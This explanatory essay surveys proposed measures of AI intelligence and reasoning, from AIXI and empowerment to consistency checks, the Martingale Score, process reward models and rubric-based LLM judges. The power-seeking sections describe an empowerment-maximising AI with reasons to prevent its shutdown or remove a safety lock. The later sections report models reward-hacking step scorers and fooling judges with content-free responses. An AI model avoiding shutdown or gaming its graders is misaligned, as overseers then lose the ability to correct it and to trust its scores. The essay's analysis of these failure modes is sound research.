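Their construction starts with any policy a computer could follow, such as "do nothing". They add an environment that behaves normally until the agent first departs from the policy, then gives zero reward forever. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it gets most of the weight. On that machine, an agent that does nothing can score within any chosen margin of the maximum. Conversely, an AIXI built for a rigged machine can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on an ordinary one. In another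 example, a single environment gets 99.9% of the weight, and one opening move leads to full reward forever while another leads to none. An agent's first action can therefore fix its score above 0.999 or below 0.001, however clever it is afterwards.

An agent also can't win on every machine by doing at least as well as another agent in every environment, as the planner did in the toy case. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another in this way across all computable environments. Wherever two agents act differently, some environment gives the first a higher reward than the second.

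The same change of reference machine does little harm to prediction, adding only a limited number of errors. A forecaster with strange starting assumptions sees the river rise whatever it forecast, so it can correct them. A controller sees only the results of its own actions. If it starts out nearly certain that opening the spillway leads to permanent disaster, it will leave the spillway shut and never learn otherwise. This is a second reason, besides the free choice of goal, why accuracy is easier to specify than control.

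Leike and Hutter accept that the rigged machines are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring short translations between machines rules out less than it seems to, because if the margin is one in a thousand, a rigged machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The requirement also leaves open which machine to translate from.

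Forcing the agent to explore helps it escape bad assumptions. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that does this and eventually performs well on average, whatever the machine. But first it has to try actions it knows are very likely to be dangerous. At the dam, that could mean opening the spillway above the town to find out whether the forecast damage is real.

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that AIXI's optimality is subjective and proposes replacing short descriptions with "weak" ones. A weak set of rules applies to many tasks, as the rules of chess apply to every game while a record of moves applies to one. Bennett proves that choosing the weakest rules consistent with experience maximises intelligence within this framework, and argues that the measure is objective because no interpreter stands between the agent and reality. But the measure counts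 tasks, and the count depends on which finite set of programs is used to describe them.

A more practical objection is that we live in one particular world, not an average of all computable worlds. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of roads. A specialised driving system would do much better on roads and worse almost everywhere else.

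Despite these problems, researchers still use the measure as a theoretical yardstick. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report to which Legg and Hutter both contributed, discusses how AI might advance from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it places at roughly median human ability, to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The report uses universal intelligence to argue that AGI and ASI lie on a continuous scale, with AIXI as an endpoint that real systems can only approach.

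The report calls this use of the score "not literal", and its working definitions rely on human standards instead. An ASI would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and do so on virtually all tasks of human interest. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the score could be restricted to such tasks, or that the reference machine could be chosen to favour them. Either step would make the measure more relevant to the dam, but someone would have to say which tasks people care about.

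### Keeping options open

*Empowerment* is defined without a reward. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a motive an agent could have without being given a task. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) says that many biological drives seem to involve control over one's surroundings. It also cites studies in which people performed better at a control task when they had more empowerment, and associated low empowerment with frustration.

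The measure treats the world as a communication channel. The agent "sends" an action $A$ and "receives" the state $S'$ that its sensors show afterwards. From state $s$, its empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathfrak E(s)=\max_{p(a)}\ \sum_{a,s'}p(a)\,p(s'\mid a,s)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid a,s)}{p(s'\mid s)} .$$

The sum is the *mutual information* between action and result, which measures how much one can learn about the agent's action from the later state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could assign probabilities to its actions.

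When each action has only one possible result, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A robot on a square grid can move in four directions or stay put. Away from the walls, its five actions lead to five different cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three cells and its empowerment is $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. Over two steps, it can reach 13 cells from the open position (3.70 bits) and six from the corner (2.58 bits).

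Unreliable actions lower the capacity. If the dam AI can choose a high or a low river and gets its choice every time, its capacity is one bit. If it gets the opposite level 10% of the time, its capacity is 0.53 bits. If the gates have no effect on the river, its capacity is zero.

*Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, stresses that the measure concerns what an agent could do. The robot can work out how much influence it would have from each cell without wandering randomly among its five options. It then goes where its influence would be greatest, so it leaves the corner for the open floor even though no one told it where to go. In practice the calculation takes a lot of computation, and *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) and *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) both look for approximations that take less.

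An AI that cares only about empowerment values having options but has no reason to use them up. At the dam, it would usually keep the reservoir about half full, which seems sensible because an empty reservoir can't raise the river and a full one can't hold back a storm. But in a drought, the farmers need the remaining water. Releasing it might cut the number of river heights the AI could produce next week from eight to two, a loss of two bits, so the AI would keep the water and let the crops die.

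The choice of sensors also introduces preferences about what matters, because influence counts only if the agent can observe it. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is, so pushing it adds nothing to the robot's perceived control. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents this choice with a matrix that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. If a designer gives the dam AI a river gauge but no view of the town, its effects on the river count towards its control and its effects on the town are left out.

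The number of bits of empowerment doesn't reflect how important the outcomes are. A switch that decides whether a town floods gives one bit, while a dial that sets a fountain to any of 100 distinguishable heights gives 6.6 bits. Recording the height in coarser steps would lower the dial's figure, and so would looking only at a moment when the fountain is off. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore defines empowerment for a fixed time horizon and resolution, which someone has to choose before it can be calculated.

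### Why options amount to power

Agents with definite goals also have reasons to gather options. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about this in 2021. They measured an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there, averaged over a broad distribution of possible goals.

An agent is at a fork where the left path leads to one final outcome and the right path leads to a choice of three. Each possible goal assigns the four outcomes values drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Going right is best for three quarters of these goals, because three of the four outcomes are on that side. The agent can secure an average value of 0.5 on the left and 0.75 on the right. Empowerment is also higher on the right, at 1.58 bits compared with 0 on the left.

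Turner and colleagues showed that, in environments with suitable symmetries, most goals favour keeping options open. If an AI has only one possible future when switched off but many when left on, most goals favour avoiding being switched off. This supports an older argument that power is *instrumentally convergent*, meaning useful for almost any final goal. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad observes that leading arguments for expecting AI systems to seek power appeal to this idea, and questions what the theorems add to it.

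The theorems describe which actions are best for most goals in a large collection, but developers don't pick goals from that collection at random. An AI trained to follow orders might have a goal for which the left path is best. The theorems also describe agents that choose perfectly, which trained systems don't. So they give a reason to check for power-seeking, but they don't show how likely it is in any particular system.

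None of these doubts would apply to an AI trained to maximise its own empowerment. Such a system would seek options because its objective rewards them. If the authority could switch it off, and being off left it with no influence, it would have a reason from the start to prevent shutdown. Empowerment can be pursued without a particular goal in mind, but making it the objective turns seeking options from a possible side effect into the aim.

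### Giving the options to people

The obvious fix is to have the AI maximise someone else's empowerment. An assistant that didn't know what the dam's operator wanted could still make sure the operator was able to get it, by clearing a jammed gate or fetching the key to the control room.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines the empowerment of a human who acts alongside a robot. It treats the robot's behaviour as part of the human's environment and lets the human respond to each new state. Over $T$ steps, the human's empowerment is

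$$\mathfrak E_h(s\mid\pi_r)=\max\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{1:t};S_t\mid \text{history before } t)\ \le\ T\log_2|\mathcal A_h| ,$$

where $\pi_r$ is the robot's policy, $A_{1:t}$ are the human's actions so far, and $|\mathcal A_h|$ is the number of actions open to the human at each step. An operator who chooses among four gate settings in each of three hours has at most 6 bits. That is also the information needed to single out one of 64 equally likely goals, and the paper states empowerment in total bits so that it can make this kind of comparison. The formula contains no goal, and the maximum doesn't predict what the operator will actually do.

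Maximising human empowerment is a much safer aim than maximising the AI's own, because it gives the AI a reason to leave people in charge. But it has the other faults of empowerment. Suppose a lock stops the night operator from flooding the lower meadow by mistake. The lock removes an outcome the operator could otherwise bring about, so an AI that maximised the operator's empowerment would have a reason to remove the lock. It would have the same reason to discourage the operator from signing a contract promising the farmers water, even if the operator wanted to sign. People often choose to have fewer options, and a measure that only counts options scores every such choice as a loss.

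The valley also has more than one person in it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* notes that the standard formula doesn't extend directly to several agents who affect each other. If the farmers can empty the reservoir whenever they like, the town can't rely on having any water. Adding up everyone's bits would also give the same total whether one person had ten bits or ten people had one each. In 2025 Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed an objective that combines people's long-term power but penalizes inequality. That is probably better than a plain sum, but how large the penalty should be is a question about fairness that can't be settled by measuring the valley.

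### What a measure without a destination leaves out

Suppose a measure of control treats all outcomes alike, so that relabelling them never changes the score. In one state of the valley, the AI can set tomorrow's river at any of eight heights below four metres, all of which leave the town dry. In another, it can choose among eight heights above four metres, all of which flood the town. Its empowerment is 3 bits in both states. A measure that scores the first state higher has to rank low water above high water, which means it partly specifies which outcomes the AI should aim for.

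Averaging over goals doesn't avoid this. Equally weighted goals that reward low water and high water cancel out, and if low water gets more weight, someone chose that weight. Universal intelligence covers both kinds of goal and measures how well an agent pursues whichever one its reward signal indicates. The authority still has to decide what the reward signal will respond to when it installs a high-scoring agent at the dam.

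The measures are more useful for describing an AI than for giving it an aim. For example, the authority might learn that a new controller can reliably produce eight different river heights, while the old one could produce two. It would have good reason to learn this before deciding who may give the controller orders and how quickly someone can shut it off.

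## Consistency: beliefs that fit together and change for good reasons

Suppose the water authority asks the dam AI for the chance that the dam will overflow at least once in the next thirty years. The AI answers 20%, and nobody can score that answer until the 2050s. But the authority can also ask today for the chance that the dam won't overflow in that time. If the AI answers 70%, something is wrong, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%. Consistency is an attractive measure of thinking because anyone can check whether a system's beliefs fit together without knowing which of them are true.

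### Making an inconsistent forecaster pay

The classic argument for consistent probabilities uses bets. Say a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the river will pass four metres this spring and a 60% chance that it won't. Someone who believed this would accept 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays \$1 if the river passes four metres, and the same price for a ticket that pays \$1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell the forecaster both tickets for \$1.20. Exactly one of them will pay, so the forecaster loses 20 cents either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. Frank Ramsey, in an essay published in 1931, and Bruno de Finetti, in a 1937 paper, used Dutch books to defend the laws of probability, since only a forecaster who breaks those laws is vulnerable to one.

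Less obvious inconsistencies also cost money. Suppose the AI gives a storm an 80% chance, a high river a 50% chance if the storm comes, and "storm and high river" a 50% chance. The first two numbers imply 40% for the third. A bookmaker can sell the AI a ticket for 50 cents that pays \$1 if there is a storm and a high river. The bookmaker then buys two tickets from the AI. One costs 50 cents and pays \$1 if the storm comes and the river is high, but refunds the price if no storm comes. The other costs 40 cents and pays 50 cents if the storm comes. Together, these trades lose the AI 10 cents whatever the weather.

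| | Storm, high river | Storm, low river | No storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket sold to the AI | −\$1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional ticket | +\$1.00 | 0 | +\$0.50 |
| Half ticket on the storm | +\$0.50 | +\$0.50 | 0 |
| Total | +\$0.50 | +\$0.50 | +\$0.50 |

The bookmaker has spent 40 cents and gets back 50 in every case.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a score. They took the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against a set of related forecasts, under market rules based on the log score. For an event with forecast $p$ and its opposite with forecast $q$, the profit is

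$$V=-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right),$$

which is zero when $p+q=1$. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, the level at which the researchers counted a check as failed. Forecasts of 89% and 1% miss 100% by the same ten points but give 0.057, because the difference between 1% and 11% matters more to a bettor than the difference between 50% and 60%.

They applied ten such checks to forecasters built on language models from 2024, using questions that had since been resolved to compare consistency with accuracy. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on opposites for more than half of the pairs. Across forecasters, the combined guaranteed profit correlated with the Brier loss at 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and at 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. Two checks on conditional probabilities had the highest correlations. The one in the table above reached 0.92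 and 0.71, and a version that chains three events together reached 0.78 and 0.75. The check on opposites correlated at 0.60 on the first set but at −0.36 on the second, where forecasters with larger violations tended to be more accurate.

Some of the correlation probably arises because better models are better at most things, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. That doesn't seem to explain all of it, since the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated less strongly with their Brier losses, at 0.55 and 0.38, though the sample of forecasters was small.

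A forecaster can pass seven of the ten checks without knowing anything, by answering 50% to every question. These seven include the check on opposites and the check that rephrasing a question doesn't change the answer. The forecaster fails the conditional check, because the probability that A and B both happen should equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A. That product is 25%, but the forecaster answers 50%. This may partly explain why conditional checks tracked accuracy best.

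Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by making it consistent. They asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and replaced its forecasts with the consistent ones that a trader would bet on. The new forecasts did better on the consistency checks used to correct them, but neither their results on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved.

Joyce proved that, for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens. But the guaranteed gain is small, and it applies only to the total. Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance that a river will pass four metres and a 60% chance that it won't. Changing both forecasts to 50% lowers their total Brier loss from 0.52 to 0.50. But if the river does pass four metres, the loss on the forecast that it would rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

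### Logical induction: a market with limited time

No real reasoner can avoid every Dutch book, because that would require being certain of every logical truth. Suppose the authority's engineers have a program that simulates a storm and takes a week to run. Its code and inputs already determine whether the simulated river passes four metres, so the answer is a matter of logic. If the simulated river does pass four metres, the laws of probability require the AI to be certain of it before anyone has run the program.

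*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakened the requirement. A reasoner only has to ensure that nobody with limited computing time can make unlimited money from it while risking a limited amount.

"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner that publishes a price $\mathbb P_n(\phi)$ on each day $n$ for every sentence $\phi$ of a mathematical language. One share of $\phi$ is worth \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise, so the price works as a probability. A slow *deductive process* publishes proofs over time. A *trader* is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell at the published prices. It must compute its strategy for day $n$ in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

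Let $T_i$ be the trades made on day $i$. Let $\mathbb W$ be any way of labelling sentences true or false that fits what the deductive process has published by day $n$. The trader *exploits* the market if the values

$$\mathbb W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)$$

over all days $n$ and all such labellings have a floor but no ceiling. A reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit is a *logical inductor*.

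For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, even after a proof appears on day ten. A trader who buys one share a day never has more than \$5 at risk, and each share bought after the proof appears brings a guaranteed profit of 50 cents. The trader's total profit grows without limit, so this reasoner is not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the deductive process proves that either $\phi$ or $\psi$ is true, but can never prove which. If $\phi$ costs 20 cents and $\psi$ costs 30, ten shares of each cost \$5 and are worth at least \$10.

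Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this criterion. Their algorithm simulates a growing number of traders, gives each a budget, and searches every day for prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the traders must adjust their trades smoothly as prices change. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it would profit at any price for the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today".

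The criterion implies a good deal about beliefs in unproved statements:

- In the limit, the probabilities obey all the laws of probability and give every theorem 100%.
- If a program can quickly write down a series of theorems $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$, then $\mathbb P_n(\phi_n)$ approaches 100%, even if the proofs take far longer than $n$ days to find.
- If nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, the inductor learns to give a 10% chance that any particular one is a 7.
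- If the inductor gives probabilities near 80% infinitely often and the share of those sentences that are true settles down, it settles at 80%.

The second guarantee shows how such guarantees are proved. If the price of the newest theorem kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents and start again. It would never risk more than \$1 at a time, and its profits would grow without limit. The inductor must therefore learn to trust the source of the theorems before it sees the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas.

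These guarantees depend on correct answers as well as consistency. The deductive process supplies those answers, which settle some of the bets, just as the river's behavior settles forecasts about it.

The algorithm is far too slow to use directly. It works through all possible efficient traders by brute force and cannot focus on the questions that someone cares about. The guarantees also have no useful deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can calculate, for every theorem, how long the inductor will take to reach a chosen level of confidence in it, such as 99%. If one could, a computer could determine whether any statement was provable by waiting that long and checking the price, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that this is impossible.

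The authority also cannot score the dam AI on this criterion. Exploitation means unlimited profit, so a reasoner could publish nonsense for a thousand years and still meet the criterion if it improved afterwards. To measure a real system, someone has to choose a limited set of traders and a limited time, and the resulting test would be something like the ten checks.

### Changing beliefs for good reasons

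A logical inductor also learns to make its current probability match what it expects its future probability to be. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning has the same property. For the household with the upstream gauge, a high reading (41% likely) would raise the chance of a flood to 66%, and a low one would lower it to 5%. The average of these two figures, weighted by how likely each reading is, is 30%, the chance the household started with. The household knows that its estimate will change, but it can't expect the estimate to rise or fall on average, because if it did, it should have adjusted the estimate already.

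Formally, if $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the belief before some reasoning or evidence and $b_{\text{post}}$ is the belief after it, then

$$\mathbb E[\,b_{\text{post}}-b_{\text{prior}}\mid b_{\text{prior}}=p\,]=0\quad\text{for every }p.$$

This is the *martingale property*. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used it to test whether language models reason towards what they already believed. They fitted a straight line to the change in belief across many questions,

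$$b_{\text{post}}-b_{\text{prior}}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,b_{\text{prior}}+\varepsilon,$$

and took the slope $\beta_1$ as the score. If beliefs that start at 80% rise to 86% on average, and beliefs that start at 20% fall to 14%, the slope is 0.12/0.60, or 0.2. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which the researchers call *belief entrenchment*.

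The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three tasks: forecasting events, judging opinions posted on a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and predicting whether a conference would accept a paper. The models reasoned either step by step or by debating a copy of themselves, with one of three system prompts. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and estimated the model's belief at each step.

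With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and prompt had positive scores. The average was 0.037 per step for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions, so the models were most entrenched on the Reddit opinions, where nobody could check the answer. A prompt to think critically made little difference overall. Debate helped with forecasting, since none of the 18 forecasting scores under debate differed reliably from zero.

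Random errors in GPT-4o's estimates can't explain the positive scores. If GPT-4o rated a first belief too high by chance, its next estimate would tend to be lower, which pushes the slope below zero. But GPT-4o was told to give its own probability after reading each step, so the score may partly measure how the reasoning sways a reader. Two human raters agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, but they read only about twenty problems each.

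In forecasting, accuracy was worse when scores were further from zero. For step-by-step reasoning, a score of zero corresponded to a Brier loss just under 0.25, the loss from always answering 50%, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to a loss above 0.25. For paper decisions, He and colleagues did not establish a link, and they suspect that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as correct answers.

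The score is much weaker as a target than as a warning sign. A model that never changes its mind gets a perfect zero, because every change in belief is zero. Other habits also get scores that bear little relation to the quality of the thinking:

| What the model does | Martingale Score | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes its beliefs | 0 | Unchanged |
| Adds five points to every well-calibrated belief | 0 | Rises by 0.0025 |
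| Starts at a well-calibrated $p$, then at random becomes certain of "yes" with chance $p$ and of "no" otherwise | 0 | Doubles (from 0.21 to 0.42 if $p$ is 70%) |
| Starts at 60% or 40%, then reasons its way to a well-calibrated 80% or 20% | 2 | Falls from 0.20 to 0.16 |

Adding five points to every starting belief violates the martingale property, but the slope doesn't detect this because the change doesn't depend on the starting belief. The model that becomes certain at random satisfies the property exactly, even though it ignores all the evidence. The model that moves from 60% to 80% gets a very poor score because its first guess was too close to 50%, even though its reasoning improves its forecasts. A score far from zero shows that the first and last beliefs don't fit together, but not which one is wrong.

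### Answers that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used consistency to train models without giving them any correct answers. Suppose the authority has 2,000 calculations from old engineering reports and wants a model to label each one correct or incorrect. For any proposed set of labels, the researchers hide one label, show a pretrained model all the others, and see how much probability it gives to the hidden one. They repeat this for every label and add up the results:

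$$\sum_i \log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the calculation and $y_i$ its label. This is *mutual predictability*. If the labels follow correctness, a model that knows arithmetic can work out the pattern and predict the hidden label. If they are random, it can't.

Marking everything "correct" would also make the labels easy to predict, so Wen and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one question as correct. They start with a few random labels, add or revise one at a time, repair contradictions, and usually keep changes that raise the score. They then train the model on the resulting labels.

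On two tasks, a model trained this way did almost as well as one trained on the true labels. It judged solutions to school mathematics problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for the model trained on true labels. On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. When the task was to pick the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot answers, the method reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on labels from people. That last task required the penalty, because without it the search almost always gave every example the same label.

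The researchers also built a task on which the method should fail. They invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked the model which of two poems was better. The model did no better than chance at picking the one this person would prefer. Its concept of a good poem doesn't favour mentions of the sun, so making its labels consistent with each other could not reveal that preference.

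The method therefore draws out concepts that the model already has. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows that several methods of this kind, including debate, exactly or approximately maximise the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to a model's answers. They work when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that produces the data. The accuracy in Wen and colleagues' experiments came largely from pretraining, where real text had corrected the model's predictions trillions of times.

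### Consistent and wrong

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* imagines a chatbot in 1543 that has learned mostly from church texts. When asked whether Copernicus is right that the earth goes around the sun, it answers honestly that he is wrong, because the Pope has said otherwise. Its answers about the planets, scripture and the tides might all support one another. If it labelled a thousand astronomical claims, each label would be easy to predict from the rest.

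A dam AI could be just as consistent about floods. Suppose it is certain that the dam will never overflow. It gives a 0% chance of overflow this year, next year and after any storm, and a 100% chance of no overflow. It passes all ten of Paleka and colleagues' checks on these questions. Its beliefs never move, so its Martingale Score is zero, and anyone who has seen a few of its answers can predict the others. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from its probabilities alone. A bookmaker who knew something about rivers would want to bet against it, but would win only if the dam overflowed.

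The best defence of consistency is that accuracy requires it, even though consistent forecasts can still be wrong. The true chances that a river will and won't run high add up to 100%, so a forecaster who gives 60% to each must be at least ten points too high on one of them. The authority using the forecasts can see this immediately, however far ahead they look, and the failed check also shows where to look for the mistake. Consistency is therefore a useful addition to a measure tied to outcomes. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports forecasting experiments in which training on accuracy also improved consistency, but training on consistency did not improve accuracy.

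Consistency can also connect questions that have answers to questions that don't. Suppose the dam AI gives a 20% chance of an overflow within thirty years, but also a 2% chance in each year, provided none has happened before. The yearly figures imply

$$1-0.98^{30}\approx 45\%,$$

so at least one of its answers is wrong. If the authority asks the AI for next year's chance at 500 similar dams, it can start scoring the yearly forecasts within twelve months. A good record there would be a reason to move the thirty-year answer towards 45%. It would not settle the matter, because the calculation also needs the yearly chance in the 2040s and 2050s, when the dam will be older and the weather may be different.

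## Judged reasoning: grading the steps instead of the answer

If the dam AI shows its working for its thirty-year overflow estimate, an engineer can check whether it used the right rainfall records and did the sums correctly, long before anyone can score the estimate itself. Training on judgements like this would extend scoring to questions that have no answer key.

Reasoning can be worth grading even when there is an answer key, because bad reasoning sometimes gives the right answer. Suppose a reservoir has room for 3.6 million cubic metres of water, and each second 150 cubic metres flow in and 50 flow out. It will fill in 3,600,000/100 = 36,000 seconds, or ten hours. An AI that forgets the outflow and also misreads the room as 5.4 million cubic metres gets the same answer, because 5,400,000/150 is also 36,000. Rewarding right answers would reinforce both mistakes, even though they probably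 won't cancel out on other problems.

### Scoring each step

A *process reward model* is a network trained to score each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-4 solve competition mathematics problems one line at a time. People marked each line as correct, wrong or ambiguous, stopping at the first wrong one. The researchers chose many solutions with wrong final answers that their current reward model had rated highly, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions and trained a model to predict the labels.

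A solution's score was the probability that all its steps were correct, which they calculated by multiplying the probabilities $p_t$ of the $T$ steps:

$$S=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t .$$

Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 30%, the score falls to 0.25.

Lightman and colleagues had one model write many solutions to each problem and used the scorer to pick the best. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, the step scorer's picks were right 72.9% of the time. A scorer trained only on whether final answers were right reached 63.8%, and taking the most common answer reached 61.3%. The two scorers were trained on different data, but grading the steps also worked better in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of scorer on the same solutions. The researchers didn't train the solution-writing model on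 the scores, so it couldn't learn to write what the scorer rated highly.

Paying people to label each step is expensive. A cheaper method has a model finish the solution several times from a given step and counts how often it succeeds. In an example from *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), three of five attempts reach the right answer, so the work up to that step scores 0.6. The score measures how well that particular model does from there, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is correct. If the model usually corrects a mistake later in the solution, the step containing the mistake will still get a high score.

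*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, explains why the company didn't rely on process reward models. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps by hand. A model trained against a learned scorer will also inevitably exploit it, and retraining the scorer takes more computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek still found such scorers good at choosing among finished answers.

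For mathematics and code, DeepSeek instead rewarded a model for matching the answer key or passing tests, and for following a required format. This raised one model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 77.9%. So a model can learn to solve hard problems without anyone grading its steps, at least when the answers can be checked.

### Training on step scores

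In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a step scorer supplies the only reward. They trained a small language model on AIME problems with each of two publicly available scorers. With one, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 4%. With the other, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only a sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which got full reward because that scorer looked for mistakes and the sentence contained none.

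The researchers then reworded the first model's solutions to new problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The average reward had been 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, but it fell to 0.472 once they changed the wording. Style therefore accounted for

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}\approx 43\%$$

of the gain. The rest survived rewording, but it can't have come from solving many more problems, since accuracy in training had stayed near zero. This was a hard test, because the model had only 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of the problems to begin with. A stronger model would have more chances to earn the reward honestly.

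The way a developer combines the step scores affects which tricks work. Adding them up rewards extra steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to write a lot of planning and little solving, which the paper calls an "armchair general". If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, their sum is 2.0, and five more planning steps at 0.9 would raise it to 6.5. The paper proposes using the lowest score instead, which would stay at 0.2. But the scorer that rewarded the one-sentence solution in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment also used the lowest score. Under that rule, a new claim can lower the score but never raise it, so it is safest to claim as little as possible. *Stop Summation* recommends adding a reward for answers that can be verified as correct, which an empty solution can't earn.

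### Rubrics and AI judges

For open-ended questions, developers often have a language model act as the judge. They may also give it a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a training reward. In the simplest version, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion $j$, recording $c_j$ as 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

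$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Suppose someone asks the dam AI whether to close the riverside campsite tonight. Using the weights from the paper, a rubric might be:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the latest gauge reading | 1.0 (essential) | Yes |
| Says how uncertain the forecast is | 0.7 (important) | No |
| Says when the next forecast is due | 0.3 (optional) | Yes |
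| Avoids unfounded reassurance | 0.9 (pitfall) | Yes |

The reward is 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. Rewarding right answers is the special case in which the only criterion is matching the answer key. A rubric can also supplement an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites mathematics rubrics that penalise bad steps which a right-answer reward would accept.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. The best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark. Compared with a judge that had no rubric, this improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that doctors wrote rubrics for, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test. The multiple-choice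 gain is smaller but more convincing, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench, so some of the 31% may come from learning what that judge scores highly.

The reference answers also supplied some of the expertise. In another experiment on HealthBench, rubrics written without reference answers led to a score of 32.0%, compared with 35.9% for rubrics written with them and 34.8% for rubrics written by people.

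### How models game the judge

Some judges mark responses correct even when they contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed and the model began producing only a few words that sounded like the start of a solution. The judge marked these responses correct even though it had the correct answer for comparison. The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten responses that contained only punctuation or a stock opening. On one set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10%, and OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 less than 1%. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote of several judgements, didn't reliably help.

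They addressed this by training judges on the kind of response that earlier ones had been getting wrong. They cut 20,000 model-written solutions to their first sentences, labelled them wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judges almost never accepted empty responses, even ones absent from their training data, and the smaller judge still agreed closely with people on real answers. This fixes one known weakness, but a model in training could still find others.

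Judges have several known weaknesses involving style, and can favour long answers, flattery, particular formats and self-praise. Parris (2026) suggests in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity in Adaptive AI Systems* that merging every kind of complaint into one score encourages a confident tone, because an answer can lose marks for admitting doubt just as it can for being false. The paper does not test this idea.

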